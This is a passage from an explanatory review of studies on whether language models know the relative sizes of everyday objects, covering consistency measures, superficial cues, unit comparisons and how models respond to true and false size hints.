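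Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with between 1.3 and 70 billion parameters on 11 kinds of knowledge, such as social relations and the properties of materials. The models did worst on spatial relations, averaging 61.5%. On these questions the best model scored 74.9% and people scored 95.8%, though many people wrongly accepted that a bakery north of someone is south of them once they turn around.

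These items state where the piano is, so they test whether a model understands "left" and "turns", not whether it knows where pianos usually stand. The same scoring method could also test knowledge of typical positions. Researchers could compare the probability of "He is inside the car" after "A man drives the car" with its probability after "A man washes the car". This would detect the verb's influence even if "inside" were more probable than "outside" after both sentences. Liu and colleagues' items already come in pairs like this.

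### Text-only models in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published such a test for a recent open text-only model, or to have run the items of Liu and colleagues or Singh and colleagues on Olmo 3, gpt-oss or DeepSeek-V4. The direct evidence on typical position comes mostly from models released between 2018 and 2022. Newer models would very probably do much better, given how much the larger models improved on colour, but how much better is a guess.

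Two recent projects depend on language models having some of this knowledge. In *LLM-GROP* (2025), a robot setting a table prompts a language model with "What is a typical way of positioning [objects] on a table?", and other software turns the reply into coordinates. Table settings are an easy case for a model that learns from text because etiquette books and websites describe them, whereas few texts explain where to stand when washing a car.

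*Text-to-Stage* (Hernandez, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a harder task. The model reads passages from classic English literature that don't mention positions and works out where the characters would stand and move on a stage. Training improved the model's scores for spatial plausibility, and people preferred the results. But a passage can have many plausible stagings besides the one its author had in mind. The item about the man washing the car has only one right answer, so it is a better test of what a model knows.

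## Whether a model's answers agree with each other

If a model answers that a sofa is larger than a chair, it should also answer that the chair is smaller than the sofa. Checking this requires no answer key and can reveal problems that accuracy scores miss. The results are easy to misread, though, because a model can be perfectly consistent and know nothing about size.

Liu and colleagues measured two kinds of agreement. Symmetry is the share of object pairs for which the model's answers agree in both orders, as with the sofa and the chair. Transitivity applies to every set of three objects A, B and C where the model gave the same answer for A compared with B as for B compared with C. It is the share of these sets in which the model also gave that answer for A compared with C. For example, a model that answers that a sofa is larger than a dog and a dog is larger than an ant should also answer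 that a sofa is larger than an ant.

### What a model can score without comparing anything

Suppose a test asks about every pair in both orders and allows only "larger" and "smaller". A model that always answers "larger" has 50% accuracy and 0% symmetry, because it contradicts itself on every pair. But its transitivity is 100%, because whenever it has answered that A is larger than B and B is larger than C, it also answers that A is larger than C.

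A model that answers at random scores about 50% on all three measures. Its answer to A against C is independent of its other two answers, so it agrees with them half the time.

A model is also perfectly transitive if it always gives the same answer for a given first object, whatever the second object is. Its answer to A against C is then the same as its answer to A against B, so no triple can fail. The program described earlier, which looks only at the first object in Liu and colleagues' size items, is one such model if it sticks to one answer for each object in the middle group.

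| Strategy | Accuracy | Symmetry | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "larger" | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Coin flips | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Random, but "larger" three times in four | about 50% | about 37.5% | about 70% |
| Looking only at the first object (Liu's size items) | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Ranking every object backwards | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Knowing every size | 100% | 100% | 100% |

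High transitivity alone therefore doesn't show that a model compares sizes. High symmetry is better evidence that a model takes both objects into account, since it can't come from repeating one word or ignoring one of the objects. But it doesn't show that the model compares their sizes either. A model that always picked the object with the longer name would be perfectly symmetric and transitive, apart from ties.

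### Pairs that a model gets right in both orders

Accuracy and symmetry together give a more useful number, the share of pairs that a model gets right in both orders. Call this share b, the accuracy a and the symmetry s. With two possible answers, each pair falls into one of three classes:

- both answers are right, so they agree
- both answers are wrong, so they also agree
- one answer is right and the other is wrong, so they contradict each other

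The contradictory pairs make up 1 − s of the total, and each of them supplies one right answer out of two. So

a = b + (1 − s) ÷ 2

and therefore

b = a − (1 − s) ÷ 2

The share of pairs that the model gets wrong in both orders is 1 − a − (1 − s) ÷ 2, where a is the share of all answers that are correct and s is the share of pairs whose two answers agree. The formula doesn't work if the test also allows an answer like "about equal", because two wrong answers can then contradict each other.

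A model that always answers "larger" gets b = 50% − 50% = 0% of pairs right in both orders, while one that guesses at random gets b = 50% − 25% = 25%, which is the chance level.

A study that reports only accuracy leaves b uncertain. If accuracy is 84%, b can be anywhere from 68% to 84%. If accuracy is 54%, b can be anywhere from 8% to 54%, so the model may answer both questions correctly for about half the pairs or for almost none.

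### RoBERTa-large on eight objects

Talmor and colleagues published enough of RoBERTa-large's answers to calculate all of this. The table below shows its answers for eight objects, with L for "larger" and S for "smaller". The object on the left comes first in the sentence, and wrong answers are in bold.

| | nail | pen | laptop | table | house | airplane | city | sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
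| nail | – | S | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| pen | **S** | – | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| laptop | L | L | – | **L** | S | S | S | S |
| table | L | L | L | – | S | **L** | S | **L** |
| house | L | L | L | L | – | **L** | S | **L** |
| airplane | L | L | L | L | L | – | **L** | **L** |
| city | L | L | L | L | L | L | – | **L** |
| sun | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | – |

The model gets 47 of the 56 answers right, or 84%. The nine errors are in nine different pairs, so it gets only 19 of the 28 pairs right in both orders, or 68%. Its symmetry is also 68%, and the formula gives the same result: 84% − 32% ÷ 2 = 68%. This is the lowest possible b for a model with 84% accuracy.

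The model gets no pair wrong in both orders, so each of its errors contradicts its answer to the same pair in the other order. For example, it answers both that the pen is smaller than the nail and that the nail is smaller than the pen. The absence of pairs with two errors could be luck, since nine errors scattered at random over the table would land in nine different pairs about 47% of the time.

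Transitivity is much higher. In 140 triples, the model gives the same answer to A against B and B against C, and in 132 of these (94%) its answer to A against C matches. In one of the eight failures, the model answers that the laptop is larger than the table and the table is larger than the sun, but that the laptop is smaller than the sun. Only the last answer is correct. In all eight failures, the answer that breaks the chain is correct, so the model would have scored higher on transitivity if it had got that answer wrong too.

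The table also shows how much the model relies on the first object. In five of the eight rows, it gives the same answer whatever the second object is. That is correct for the nail and the sun, the smallest and largest objects, but not for the pen, the airplane and the city. When the sun comes second, the model correctly answers "smaller" for the nail, the pen and the laptop but wrongly answers "larger" for the four bigger objects, as we would expect if the first object largely determined the answer.

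A rule that used only the first object, answering "smaller" for the four smallest and "larger" for the four largest, would get 44 of the 56 answers right and 16 of the 28 pairs right in both orders. RoBERTa-large gets only three more answers and three more pairs right than this rule. When the first object is the laptop, the table or the house, its answers change with the second object, mostly in the right direction. So it does some comparing, but eight objects are too few to tell how much.

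Five of the nine contradictory pairs are neighbours in the size order, and close pairs also produce contradictions in other kinds of comparison. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models judge which of two texts is easier for students to understand and compared their choices with teachers' choices. Swapping the order of the texts changed the models' answers mostly on close pairs, though every model also gave contradictory answers on a few pairs that the teachers had ranked far apart. Larger models usually produced fewer intransitive triples than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma-3-4B produced far more of them than GPT-5.4-nano, but its agreement with the teachers was not significantly lower.

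### The consistency figures of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues report consistency for the text-only model that did best on each kind of item, RoBERTa-large for size and BERT-large for height. The last two columns below come from the formula.

| | Accuracy | Symmetry | Transitivity | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, size | 54.1% | 37.5% | 71.9% | about 23% | about 15% |
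| BERT-large, height | 50.8% | 25.9% | 73.1% | about 14% | about 12% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Random, but "larger" three times in four | 50% | 37.5% | 70% | 19% | 19% |

The derived figures are approximate because the accuracies are averages over five runs, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they combined the runs when measuring consistency.

RoBERTa-large got about 23% of the size pairs right in both orders, slightly fewer than random guessing would. Its two answers contradicted each other on 62.5% of the pairs, more than random guessing would produce, so it must have favoured one of the two words. A model that ignored the objects and picked "larger" at random 75% of the time would have almost the same symmetry and transitivity as RoBERTa-large, although Liu and colleagues describe RoBERTa-large's transitivity of 71.9% as high. RoBERTa-large's only advantage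 over such a model is that it was right in both orders somewhat more often than it was wrong in both (23% of pairs against 15%).

BERT-large's height answers contradicted each other on about three pairs in four. A random model that contradicted itself as often would have a transitivity of about 83%, so BERT-large's 73% is no sign of knowledge either. It may be lower because the wordings in the five runs biased its answers differently.

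Liu and colleagues also counted how often RoBERTa-large called each object the larger one. The counts should rise with object size, from the ant to the plane, but they were in no clear order, and the model seldom called the cinema the larger object.

### Direct comparisons and the model's own numbers

A model's answers can also conflict across different kinds of question. It might say that one river is longer than another but give the first a shorter length in kilometres. Lehmann and colleagues tested this in the study described earlier, which covered ten quantities and used data from the online database Wikidata.

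| Things compared | Quantity | Number of things | How often the better-known one is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Height | 1,000 | 50% |
| Mountains | Elevation | 997 | 56% |
| Rivers | Length | 999 | 61% |
| Cities | Population | 1,000 | 63% |
| Countries | Population | 196 | 68% |
| Universities | Students | 1,000 | 61% |
| Stadiums | Capacity | 999 | 65% |
| People | Social media followers | 999 | 58% |
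| Peppers | Spiciness | 45 | 61% |
| Chemical elements | Atomic number | 118 | 24% |

Only buildings, mountains and rivers involve physical size, and all three lists consist of individual things with names rather than kinds of thing such as cups and sofas. The researchers paired each entry with one thing chosen at random from the lower half of its list and one from the upper half, so that the test included both close and easy comparisons.Besides asking the 12 versions of each comparison, they asked each model for the quantity itself in three wordings, and kept the answer in which the model was most confident. This gave three scores:

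- pairwise accuracy, the share of direct comparisons that were right
- numerical accuracy, the share of pairs that the model's own numbers put in the right order
- internal consistency, the share of direct comparisons that agreed with the model's own numbers

Numerical accuracy was much higher than pairwise accuracy. Ranking by numbers also guarantees that the comparisons are symmetric and transitive. Once each river has a single length, the order in which a question names two rivers can't affect the result, and no loops can form.

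But the comparison somewhat favours the numerical answers. The researchers used the most confident of three numerical answers but averaged the direct comparisons over all 12 versions. When a reply contained several numbers, their program took the one closest to the truth, assuming the others were things like dates. These choices probably don't explain the whole gap, which was large, but a fairer test would have taken a majority vote over the 12 direct answers.

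Larger models had higher pairwise accuracy, but not always higher numerical accuracy. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ranked things by number better than some much larger models, yet did worse on direct comparisons. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the larger models were better at direct comparisons because they made better use of what they knew, not because they knew more.

The evidence from Llama3-8B is weaker than it looks. On average, the program couldn't extract a number from 11.4% of Llama3-8B's replies, versus less than 4% for the other models, and for one of the ten quantities the rate was 47.6%. The researchers left those pairs out of all three scores. If Llama3-8B tended to give no number for things it knew little about, its numerical accuracy was measured on an easier set of pairs. Mistral-7B is the better example because it gave usable numbers more than 99% of the time.

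### Order, fame and word association

If the models weren't using their numbers, they must have been using something else. Lehmann and colleagues measured the influence of three superficial cues.

The first cue is the order in which the question names the two things. The second is their popularity, estimated from Wikipedia page views. The third is word association, measured with a set of word vectors called ConceptNet Numberbatch. Each name is scored by how much closer it is to five words like "tallest" than to five words like "shortest". This score can mislead, as it ranks the Red Fort in Delhi, at 33 metres, as taller than the Colonius tower in Cologne, at 266 metres.

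The cues are hard to separate in ordinary data because they tend to agree with the truth and with each other. Mount Everest is the highest mountain, one of the most famous, and probably the one that appears most often near the word "highest". If a model picks Everest, we can't tell whether it used height, fame, or word association. A model that always chose the better-known country as the more populous one would be right 68% of the time, and its answers would be perfectly symmetric and transitive, even though it used no information about population.

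To separate the cues, the researchers described each question by four yes/no facts:

- whether the larger thing comes first in the question
- whether the larger thing is the better known
- whether the larger thing is the one more closely associated with words like "tallest"
- whether the model's own numbers rank the pair correctly

These facts can combine in 16 ways. The researchers kept as many questions from each combination as the rarest one had, so that no fact predicted another. This discarded most of the data. For Qwen3-32B, 3,872 of 18,322 answers about rivers remained, and 90 of 4,704 about countries.

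They then divided the model's accuracy when a cue was present by its accuracy when the cue was absent. If a model is right 60% of the time when the larger thing is better known and 40% of the time when it is not, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference to accuracy.

Order was the strongest of the three superficial cues. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association, and both effects appeared in models of every size. The effect of a model's own numbers grew with model size, reaching a ratio of about 1.5 for the largest models. For most of the small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than whether their own numbers were right.

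Lehmann and colleagues point out that the ratios can't be compared exactly between models. A cue that adds 20 points to a model's accuracy gives a ratio of 1.5 if the accuracy was 40% without the cue, but only 1.29 if it was 70%. Some models favour the first position and others the second, so the researchers always divided the higher accuracy by the lower one, which means the order ratio can't fall below 1.

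Popularity probably stands in for how often something appears in a model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo models' training text. The models' popularity judgements matched these counts better than they matched Wikipedia page views, especially when the models compared two names. The pull towards well-known names extends beyond comparisons to multiple-choice questions, where *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured it across 22 models.

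How often an everyday object is mentioned would be a poor guide to its size, because people write a great deal about small things such as coins and phones. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Talmor and colleagues controlled for this frequency in their experiments.

### How small and large models differ

Lehmann and colleagues next tried to predict each model's choices, right or wrong, from the three superficial cues alone. Using logistic regression, a simple statistical model, they predicted between 59% and 70% of the choices, depending on the language model. For the smallest models, this was more accurate than assuming they would follow their own numbers. For the larger models, their own numbers predicted the choices slightly better than the cues did.

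The researchers argue that most answers come from one of these two sources, because few answers disagreed with both predictions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model choosing at random between two answers would match at least one of two unrelated predictions 75% of the time.

As a stronger test, the researchers took the questions where the model's answer, its numbers and the cues all agreed, and asked them again with the two names swapped. The smaller and medium-sized models, especially OLMo2-7B, often switched to the other answer. The larger models mostly kept theirs.

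The larger models also followed their numbers more often when the numbers were far apart. The average gap between a model's two numbers was larger when it followed them than when it followed the cues, by about 0.04 standard deviations for models with around 1 billion parameters and about 0.79 for those with 32 billion. Large models also tended to follow the cues when their numbers were inaccurate or varied with the wording.

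Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as a strategy in which large models rely on their numbers when the numbers are trustworthy and fall back on cues when they aren't, while small models don't make this distinction. But the experiment can't distinguish such a strategy from a simpler mechanism, in which a model adds together a noisy comparison of sizes and a few superficial preferences. The comparison would then outweigh the preferences when the sizes are far apart, and the preferences would outweigh the comparison when the sizes are close, without the model choosing between methods.

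### What step-by-step reasoning changes

The three Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering. When they did, their internal consistency rose by 5 to 9 points, about as much as their pairwise accuracy. The effects of order, popularity and word association became negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, but order was still decisive in the 1.7-billion version.

If the models had written down both numbers and compared them, internal consistency should have been close to 100%, but it was well below that. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning to find out why. Often the text gave an answer before mentioning any numbers, then added numbers only to support it. Some replies skipped the reasoning or ran past the limit of 1,024 tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found misleading reasoning on factual comparisons,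 though it describes such cases as real but rare.

In other cases the numbers in the model's reasoning differed from those it gave when asked directly, and were sometimes better. Asked for the lengths of two rivers, Qwen3-32B gave 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka. The true lengths are 49 km and 73 km. While reasoning about which is shorter, it put the Breg at perhaps 30 km and the Krka at around 70 km, and correctly chose the Breg. This lowers the model's internal consistency because its earlier numbers wrongly made the Krka shorter, so part of the remaining inconsistency comes from the model correcting itself.

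### Comparing quantities with units

Someone who wants consistent size comparisons might therefore ask a model for two measurements and have it compare them, but this can go wrong if the units differ. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

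The ratio of 110 cm to 1.2 m is the ratio of the numbers (110 ÷ 1.2, or about 92) times the ratio of the units (1/100). The result is about 0.92, so 110 cm is slightly shorter. The models were nearly always right when this combined ratio was far from 1 and much less accurate when it was close to 1. The pattern held for lengths and weights, in metric and imperial units, and across different wordings.

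The researchers then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one quantity over the other when comparing lengths in metric units. Two facts alone, which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit, explained 82% of the variation in preference, while the true ratio of the quantities explained 69%. When the quantities differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the two facts explained 76% and the true ratio 2%.

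The true ratio hardly varies among close comparisons, so it can't explain much, and the 2% is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. The 76% is more informative. It suggests that in close comparisons the model mostly follows a fixed preference for the larger number or the larger unit, and doesn't convert the quantities to a common unit. Sasaki and colleagues note that their method can't rule out that the model also does some exact conversion.

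A model could therefore correctly represent a horse as about 160 cm tall and a door as about 2 m, and still put them in the wrong order. It's safer to ask for both heights in the same unit, or to have an ordinary program convert and compare them. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found a similar gap for numbers in different notations. Models' activations represent these numbers well, but the models compare them only slightly better than chance.

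Qwen3-4B-Base also had high symmetry. When the researchers swapped the two quantities in 5,000 questions, it chose the same quantity in 93.9% of them. It still made errors in close comparisons. A larger number or unit stays with its quantity when the order changes, so the model gave the same wrong answer in both orders.

### Asking the same question again

Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can also contradict themselves when given the same question again. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) measured this with 100 short puzzles that most adults should find easy. In one, a boat needs repairing at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model has to say whether to walk or sail there. The right answer is to sail, since the boat has to be at the dock.

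Accuracy here is the share of all answers that were right, and consistency is the share of questions that the model got right every time. Tang describes ten attempts per question, but the results list 300 answers per model for 100 questions, so each question probably got three. The last column below shows accuracy cubed, which is what consistency would be if a model had the same chance of being right on every question and every attempt.

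| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Gap in points | Consistency if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 6.3 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 6.3 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 7.7 | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 16.3 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% | 10.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 7.7 | 35% |
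| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% | 12.7 | 6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 15.7 | 6% |

Tang takes the gaps as a sign that the models' reasoning is partly random. There is some randomness, since Claude Haiku 4.5 must have given both right and wrong answers to at least 25 of the 100 questions. But every model was far more consistent than it would have been if its errors were random, so on most questions a model was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

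The size of the gap also depends on how the model is set to choose its next word. If it always picked the most probable one, its answer would be the same every time and the gap would be zero, though its knowledge would not have changed. *BrainBench* also provides little evidence about text-only models, since the models it tested can process images.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used repeated questions to study loops, where a model puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. Two of their seven models, gpt-oss-20b and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, probably or certainly learned only from text. In two tasks with factual answers, the models compared the populations of 50 US cities and the half-lives of 50 isotopes, judging each pair several times, in four wordings and both orders.

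The researchers tested a stricter rule than ordinary transitivity. If a model picks A over B in 70% of attempts and B over C in 80%, it should pick A over C in at least 80%. A model with one underlying ranking and the same amount of random noise for every item would follow this rule. All seven models broke it on every task, significantly more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. So differences in wording and order can't explain all the inconsistency.

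Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several internally consistent rankings, one of which applies on each attempt. They estimated how many rankings were needed to explain each model's answers. For city populations, the estimate was one for both Gemma models, about two for gpt-oss-20b and nearly five for Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 estimate is doubtful because the method became unreliable at five rankings in tests on artificial data.

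A model with a single ranking can also break the rule if it knows some items better than others. Suppose it knows the populations of cities A and B well but has only a vague idea of C's. It may pick A over B every time, but A over C in 60% of attempts and B over C in 55%. The rule requires 100% for A over C, so the model fails, even though its average ranking stays A, B, C. Chawla and colleagues' test assumes equal noise for every item, so it can't exclude this explanation.

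For everyday objects, several size rankings are plausible for a simpler reason, which is that "bigger" is ambiguous. A ladder is bigger than a refrigerator by length, a refrigerator is bigger than an armchair by height, and an armchair is bigger than a ladder by volume. Each answer is defensible, but together they form a loop. A test that asked about length and volume separately would show whether such a loop comes from the wording or from the model.

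## Direct questions, with true and false hints

Around 2022, developers began training language models further on written instructions and good replies to them, a step called instruction tuning. Researchers could then ask a model directly which of two things is bigger. They could also put a hint before the question, such as the size of each thing, and see whether the answer changed. A false hint tests whether the model relies on what it learned in training or on what it has just read.

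### From proton to universe

Shu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *POSQA*, wrote 12,000 questions about 92 things, from a proton to the universe. They took the sizes from Universcale, the camera maker Nikon's display of objects of every scale. Half the questions ask "Is X bigger than Y?" and the other half ask "Which one is bigger between X and Y?" Each pair appears with "bigger" and with "smaller", so "yes" and "no" are right equally often.

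The models were GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time, and four sizes of Google's Flan-T5 (up to 3 billion parameters). All were instruction-tuned, and none accepts images. OpenAI and Google report training GPT-3 and Flan-T5 on text, but OpenAI has published little about GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data.

Without a hint, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 69% of the yes/no questions and 73% of the "which one" questions right. GPT-3 got 52% and 69%, and the largest Flan-T5 scored 58% and 72%.

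GPT-3's 52% accuracy is weak evidence about its knowledge of size, because its F1 score was only 38%. On a balanced test, a model can get both scores only by giving the same answer to about 97% of the questions. Shu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 often began with the wrong answer and then correctly explained which thing was bigger. When they had it reason before answering, its accuracy on 50 yes/no questions rose from 52% to 62%. That is only five more right answers, but it is what we would expect if the first word was the problem.

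Shu and colleagues gave 100 of the questions to four people, who got 88% right from memory and 86% when they could look things up. ChatGPT got 77%. Looking things up should have helped people but didn't, so some of their misses probably come from unclear questions or doubtful answers in the key. It seems fairer to compare the models with the human score of about 87% than with 100%.

Shu and colleagues say in their abstract that they analyze the reporting bias of different objects. They count the models' mistakes on each object, and find the most for the AIDS virus and the fewest for Mars. They didn't count how often text mentions either one, so the result doesn't show whether mistakes are related to mentions. The models also made more mistakes on things of similar size. They may do badly on the AIDS virus because few texts give its size, or because the list contains several other microscopic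 things close to it in size.

### How a reply becomes an answer

A chat model can word its reply in any way, so a program has to decide which answer the reply contains. For the yes/no questions, Shu and colleagues counted a reply as "yes" if it contained "yes" and as "no" if it contained "no". They don't explain how they counted replies that contained both. If the program searched for the letters rather than the whole word, it would also have found "no" in "not", "know" and "enormous".

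For the "which one" questions, the program measured the Levenshtein distance from the reply to each object's name, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. It took the nearer name as the answer. This works well if the model replies "Mars" or "mars.", but it fails on full sentences. Turning the reply "Mars is bigger than the AIDS virus" into "Mars" takes 30 deletions, but turning it into "AIDS virus" takes only 24, so the program would record the virus as the bigger object.

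When a reply contains both names, the scoring rule picks the longer one, whatever the model answered. Shu and colleagues don't report how many replies contained both names. Chat models tend to answer in sentences, so the rule may have lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score more than the other models' scores.

### True sizes and swapped sizes

In their main hint, Shu and colleagues gave both sizes before the question, in the form "The size of X is … The size of Y is …". In the false version they swapped the sizes, so an atom might be given the size of the Solar System and vice versa.

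| Model | Question | No hint | True sizes | Swapped sizes | True + swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | yes/no | 58% | 87% | 23% | 110 |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | which one | 72% | 88% | 18% | 106 |
| GPT-3 | yes/no | 52% | 73% | 42% | 115 |
| GPT-3 | which one | 69% | 89% | 25% | 114 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes/no | 69% | 90% | 38% | 128 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | which one | 73% | 90% | 29% | 119 |

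In the swapped version, the correct answer is still the one that is true in the real world, so a model that follows the hint scores low even if it has learned the real sizes. Shu and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on the prompt than on what they have stored.

The last column of the table adds each model's scores with true and false sizes. A model that used only the sizes in the prompt would reverse every answer when the sizes were swapped, so its two scores would add up to 100, however badly it read the numbers. All six sums are above 100, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's are the highest. If either the printed sizes or the model's stored ones decide each answer, the stored ones must have decided at least 28% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's yes/no answers. They can't have decided more than 48%, because only the printed sizes can produce the 52-point gap between its two scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the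 model with the best knowledge of size, was therefore also the one that false sizes misled least completely.

The rise to 90% with true sizes is harder to interpret, because a hint can raise the score even when it contains no information. When Shu and colleagues replaced both sizes with a placeholder, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the yes/no questions still rose from 69% to 80%, though its score on the "which one" questions fell from 73% to 64%. About half of the gain from true sizes on the yes/no questions may therefore come from the changed form of the prompt. The position of the sizes also matters. On a sample of 50 yes/no questions, GPT-3 scored 78% when the sizes came before the question and 50% when they came after it.

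A hint that gave only one of the two sizes was a harder test, since the model had to compare that size with one it had stored. These hints raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 0 to 6 points. Shu and colleagues also had GPT-3 write a sentence about the size of each thing and put those sentences in the prompt. This raised GPT-3's score on the "which one" questions from 69% to 76% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 73% to 83%. GPT-3 had evidently stored sizes that it didn't use when asked to compare things directly. Lehmann and colleagues later found much the same with rivers and buildings.

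It is unclear why the best scores stop at 90%, since anyone who could read the two sizes would score 100%. On the "which one" questions, models with 3 billion and 175 billion parameters scored within a point of each other, which suggests that the same obstacle limited both. The obstacle may be the rule that favours longer names. It may also be comparing units, which Sasaki and colleagues found hard for models when the two quantities are close. But POSQA's objects span about forty powers of ten, so few pairs are that close, and units probably explain only a small part of the missing 10 points.

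### A monitor in a key box

Kondo and colleagues also gave models context that contradicts ordinary sizes, but the reader has to infer the sizes from their sentences. For example, if there is a house inside a light bulb, the bulb must be bigger than the house. Their dataset, CConS, has 1,112 sentences built from 139 templates such as "X contains Y" and "X is covered by Y". They collected the verb phrases from a learner's dictionary of 5,000 words and kept only those that show which thing is bigger, excluding verbs such as "beats".

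A program filled the templates from a list of 195 nouns, and each slot accepted only nouns with suitable properties, such as being able to hold other things. Some of the sentences fit ordinary sizes ("He found a key in a key box") and others conflicted with them ("He found a monitor in a key box"). The question was "Which is bigger in this situation, X or Y?", and the right answer was the one the sentence implied, even if it was absurd. In a third condition, there was no sentence and the question was which is bigger in general.

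| | Context fits | Context conflicts | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85.6% | 41.5% | 76.4% |
| GPT-3, sentences with "in" or "into" | 94.0% | 56.7% | |
| GPT-3, other sentences | 78.8% | 29.6% | |
| T0++ | 68.2% | 53.0% | 58.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 72.0% | 34.6% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.2% | 41.3% | 63.9% |
| People | 81.4% | 79.8% | 79.1% |

T0++ is an instruction-tuned model from the BigScience research project, and the next two are masked models. If GPT-3 ignored the sentences, it would answer as it does without them and score about 76% where the context fits and 24% where it conflicts. The sentences did affect its answers, but mainly when they contained "in" or "into". When the verb alone indicated the sizes, GPT-3 scored 29.6% on the conflicting sentences, only about 6 points more than if it had ignored them.

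People scored about 80% in all three conditions. The absurd sentences hardly affected their scores, so CConS tests an ordinary human ability. But people also missed a fifth of the questions that had no context and asked only which of two familiar things is bigger. Kondo and colleagues had excluded workers who failed easy questions or always gave the same answer. Some of the remaining mistakes may be carelessness, and workers could also decline to choose. The rest suggest that the answer key is open to dispute for many pairs. For example, "A marble fills a bin" is labeled as fitting ordinary sizes, though a single marble can't fill a bin. GPT-3 also scored 4 points higher than people where the context fits, which is hard to believe on such simple questions unless the answer key explains part of the difference.

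CConS is also relevant to the two conflicting scores for RoBERTa-large, 84% in the original test and 54% in that of Liu and colleagues. For the masked models, Kondo and colleagues used nearly the same sentence as Talmor and colleagues, "the size of X is probably much ____ than the size of Y", but with different objects. RoBERTa-large scored 63.9% without context, though the disputed key lowers this figure somewhat. The wording that worked so well in *oLMpics* worked less well on other objects, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two scores.

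### Why a false number works and a verb doesn't

The results on the two datasets seem to contradict each other. GPT-3's answers agreed with the false sizes on 75% of the "which one" questions in POSQA, but with the sentence on only 41.5% of the conflicting questions in CConS. This is hard to see from the accuracy figures because following the context counts as wrong in POSQA and right in CConS.

The absurdity of the context doesn't explain the difference. An atom as big as the Solar System is at least as absurd as a house in a light bulb, and GPT-3 mostly went along with it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) does give some support to the idea that a model takes the house to be a toy or a writing error and goes on assuming ordinary sizes. In that paper, models adopted the answer in the prompt on most datasets but resisted one whose claims were openly counterfactual.

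Differences in how well GPT-3 knew the objects don't explain much either. Without a hint, it scored 69% on POSQA's "which one" questions, only a little below its 76% on those in CConS.

The contexts differ most in how much the model has to infer. POSQA's hint gives both sizes, so the model only has to compare two numbers. With "A desk is covered by a handkerchief", it has to infer that the covering object is at least as big as the covered one, and then let that override what it knows about desks. The results within CConS fit this explanation, since "in" makes it almost explicit which object is bigger and most verbs don't.

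POSQA's false hints therefore mostly test reading. They show that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo repeat an explicit claim about size more often than they correct it. The part of CConS without context measures stored knowledge. Its conflicting sentences measure both reading and stored knowledge, so a low score on them could mean either that the model didn't infer the sizes from the verb, or that it did but still answered from the sizes it had stored.

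Invented nouns would separate these two. No model has a stored size for a "blick" or a "dax", so if it can work out from "A blick is covered by a dax" that the dax is bigger, it understands the verb. *MemoReason* (2026) uses a similar design for questions about documents, building a factual and a fictitious version of each document from the same template, because earlier comparisons often changed the difficulty of the text along with its truth. CConS is partly open to the same objection, since its fitting and conflicting sentences use the same templates but different nouns.

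### False statements and newer models

Nobody seems to have published scores on POSQA or CConS for models released in 2025 or 2026. Several researchers have tested such models on false statements about other subjects, and the results look much like those from POSQA's swapped sizes.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and put one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. DeepSeek V3, the only text-only model of the five, behaved the same way.

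The models followed the false sentence less often when he presented it in other ways. When they had already answered the question and he then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Here the models also kept their answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. When he told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the sentence 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

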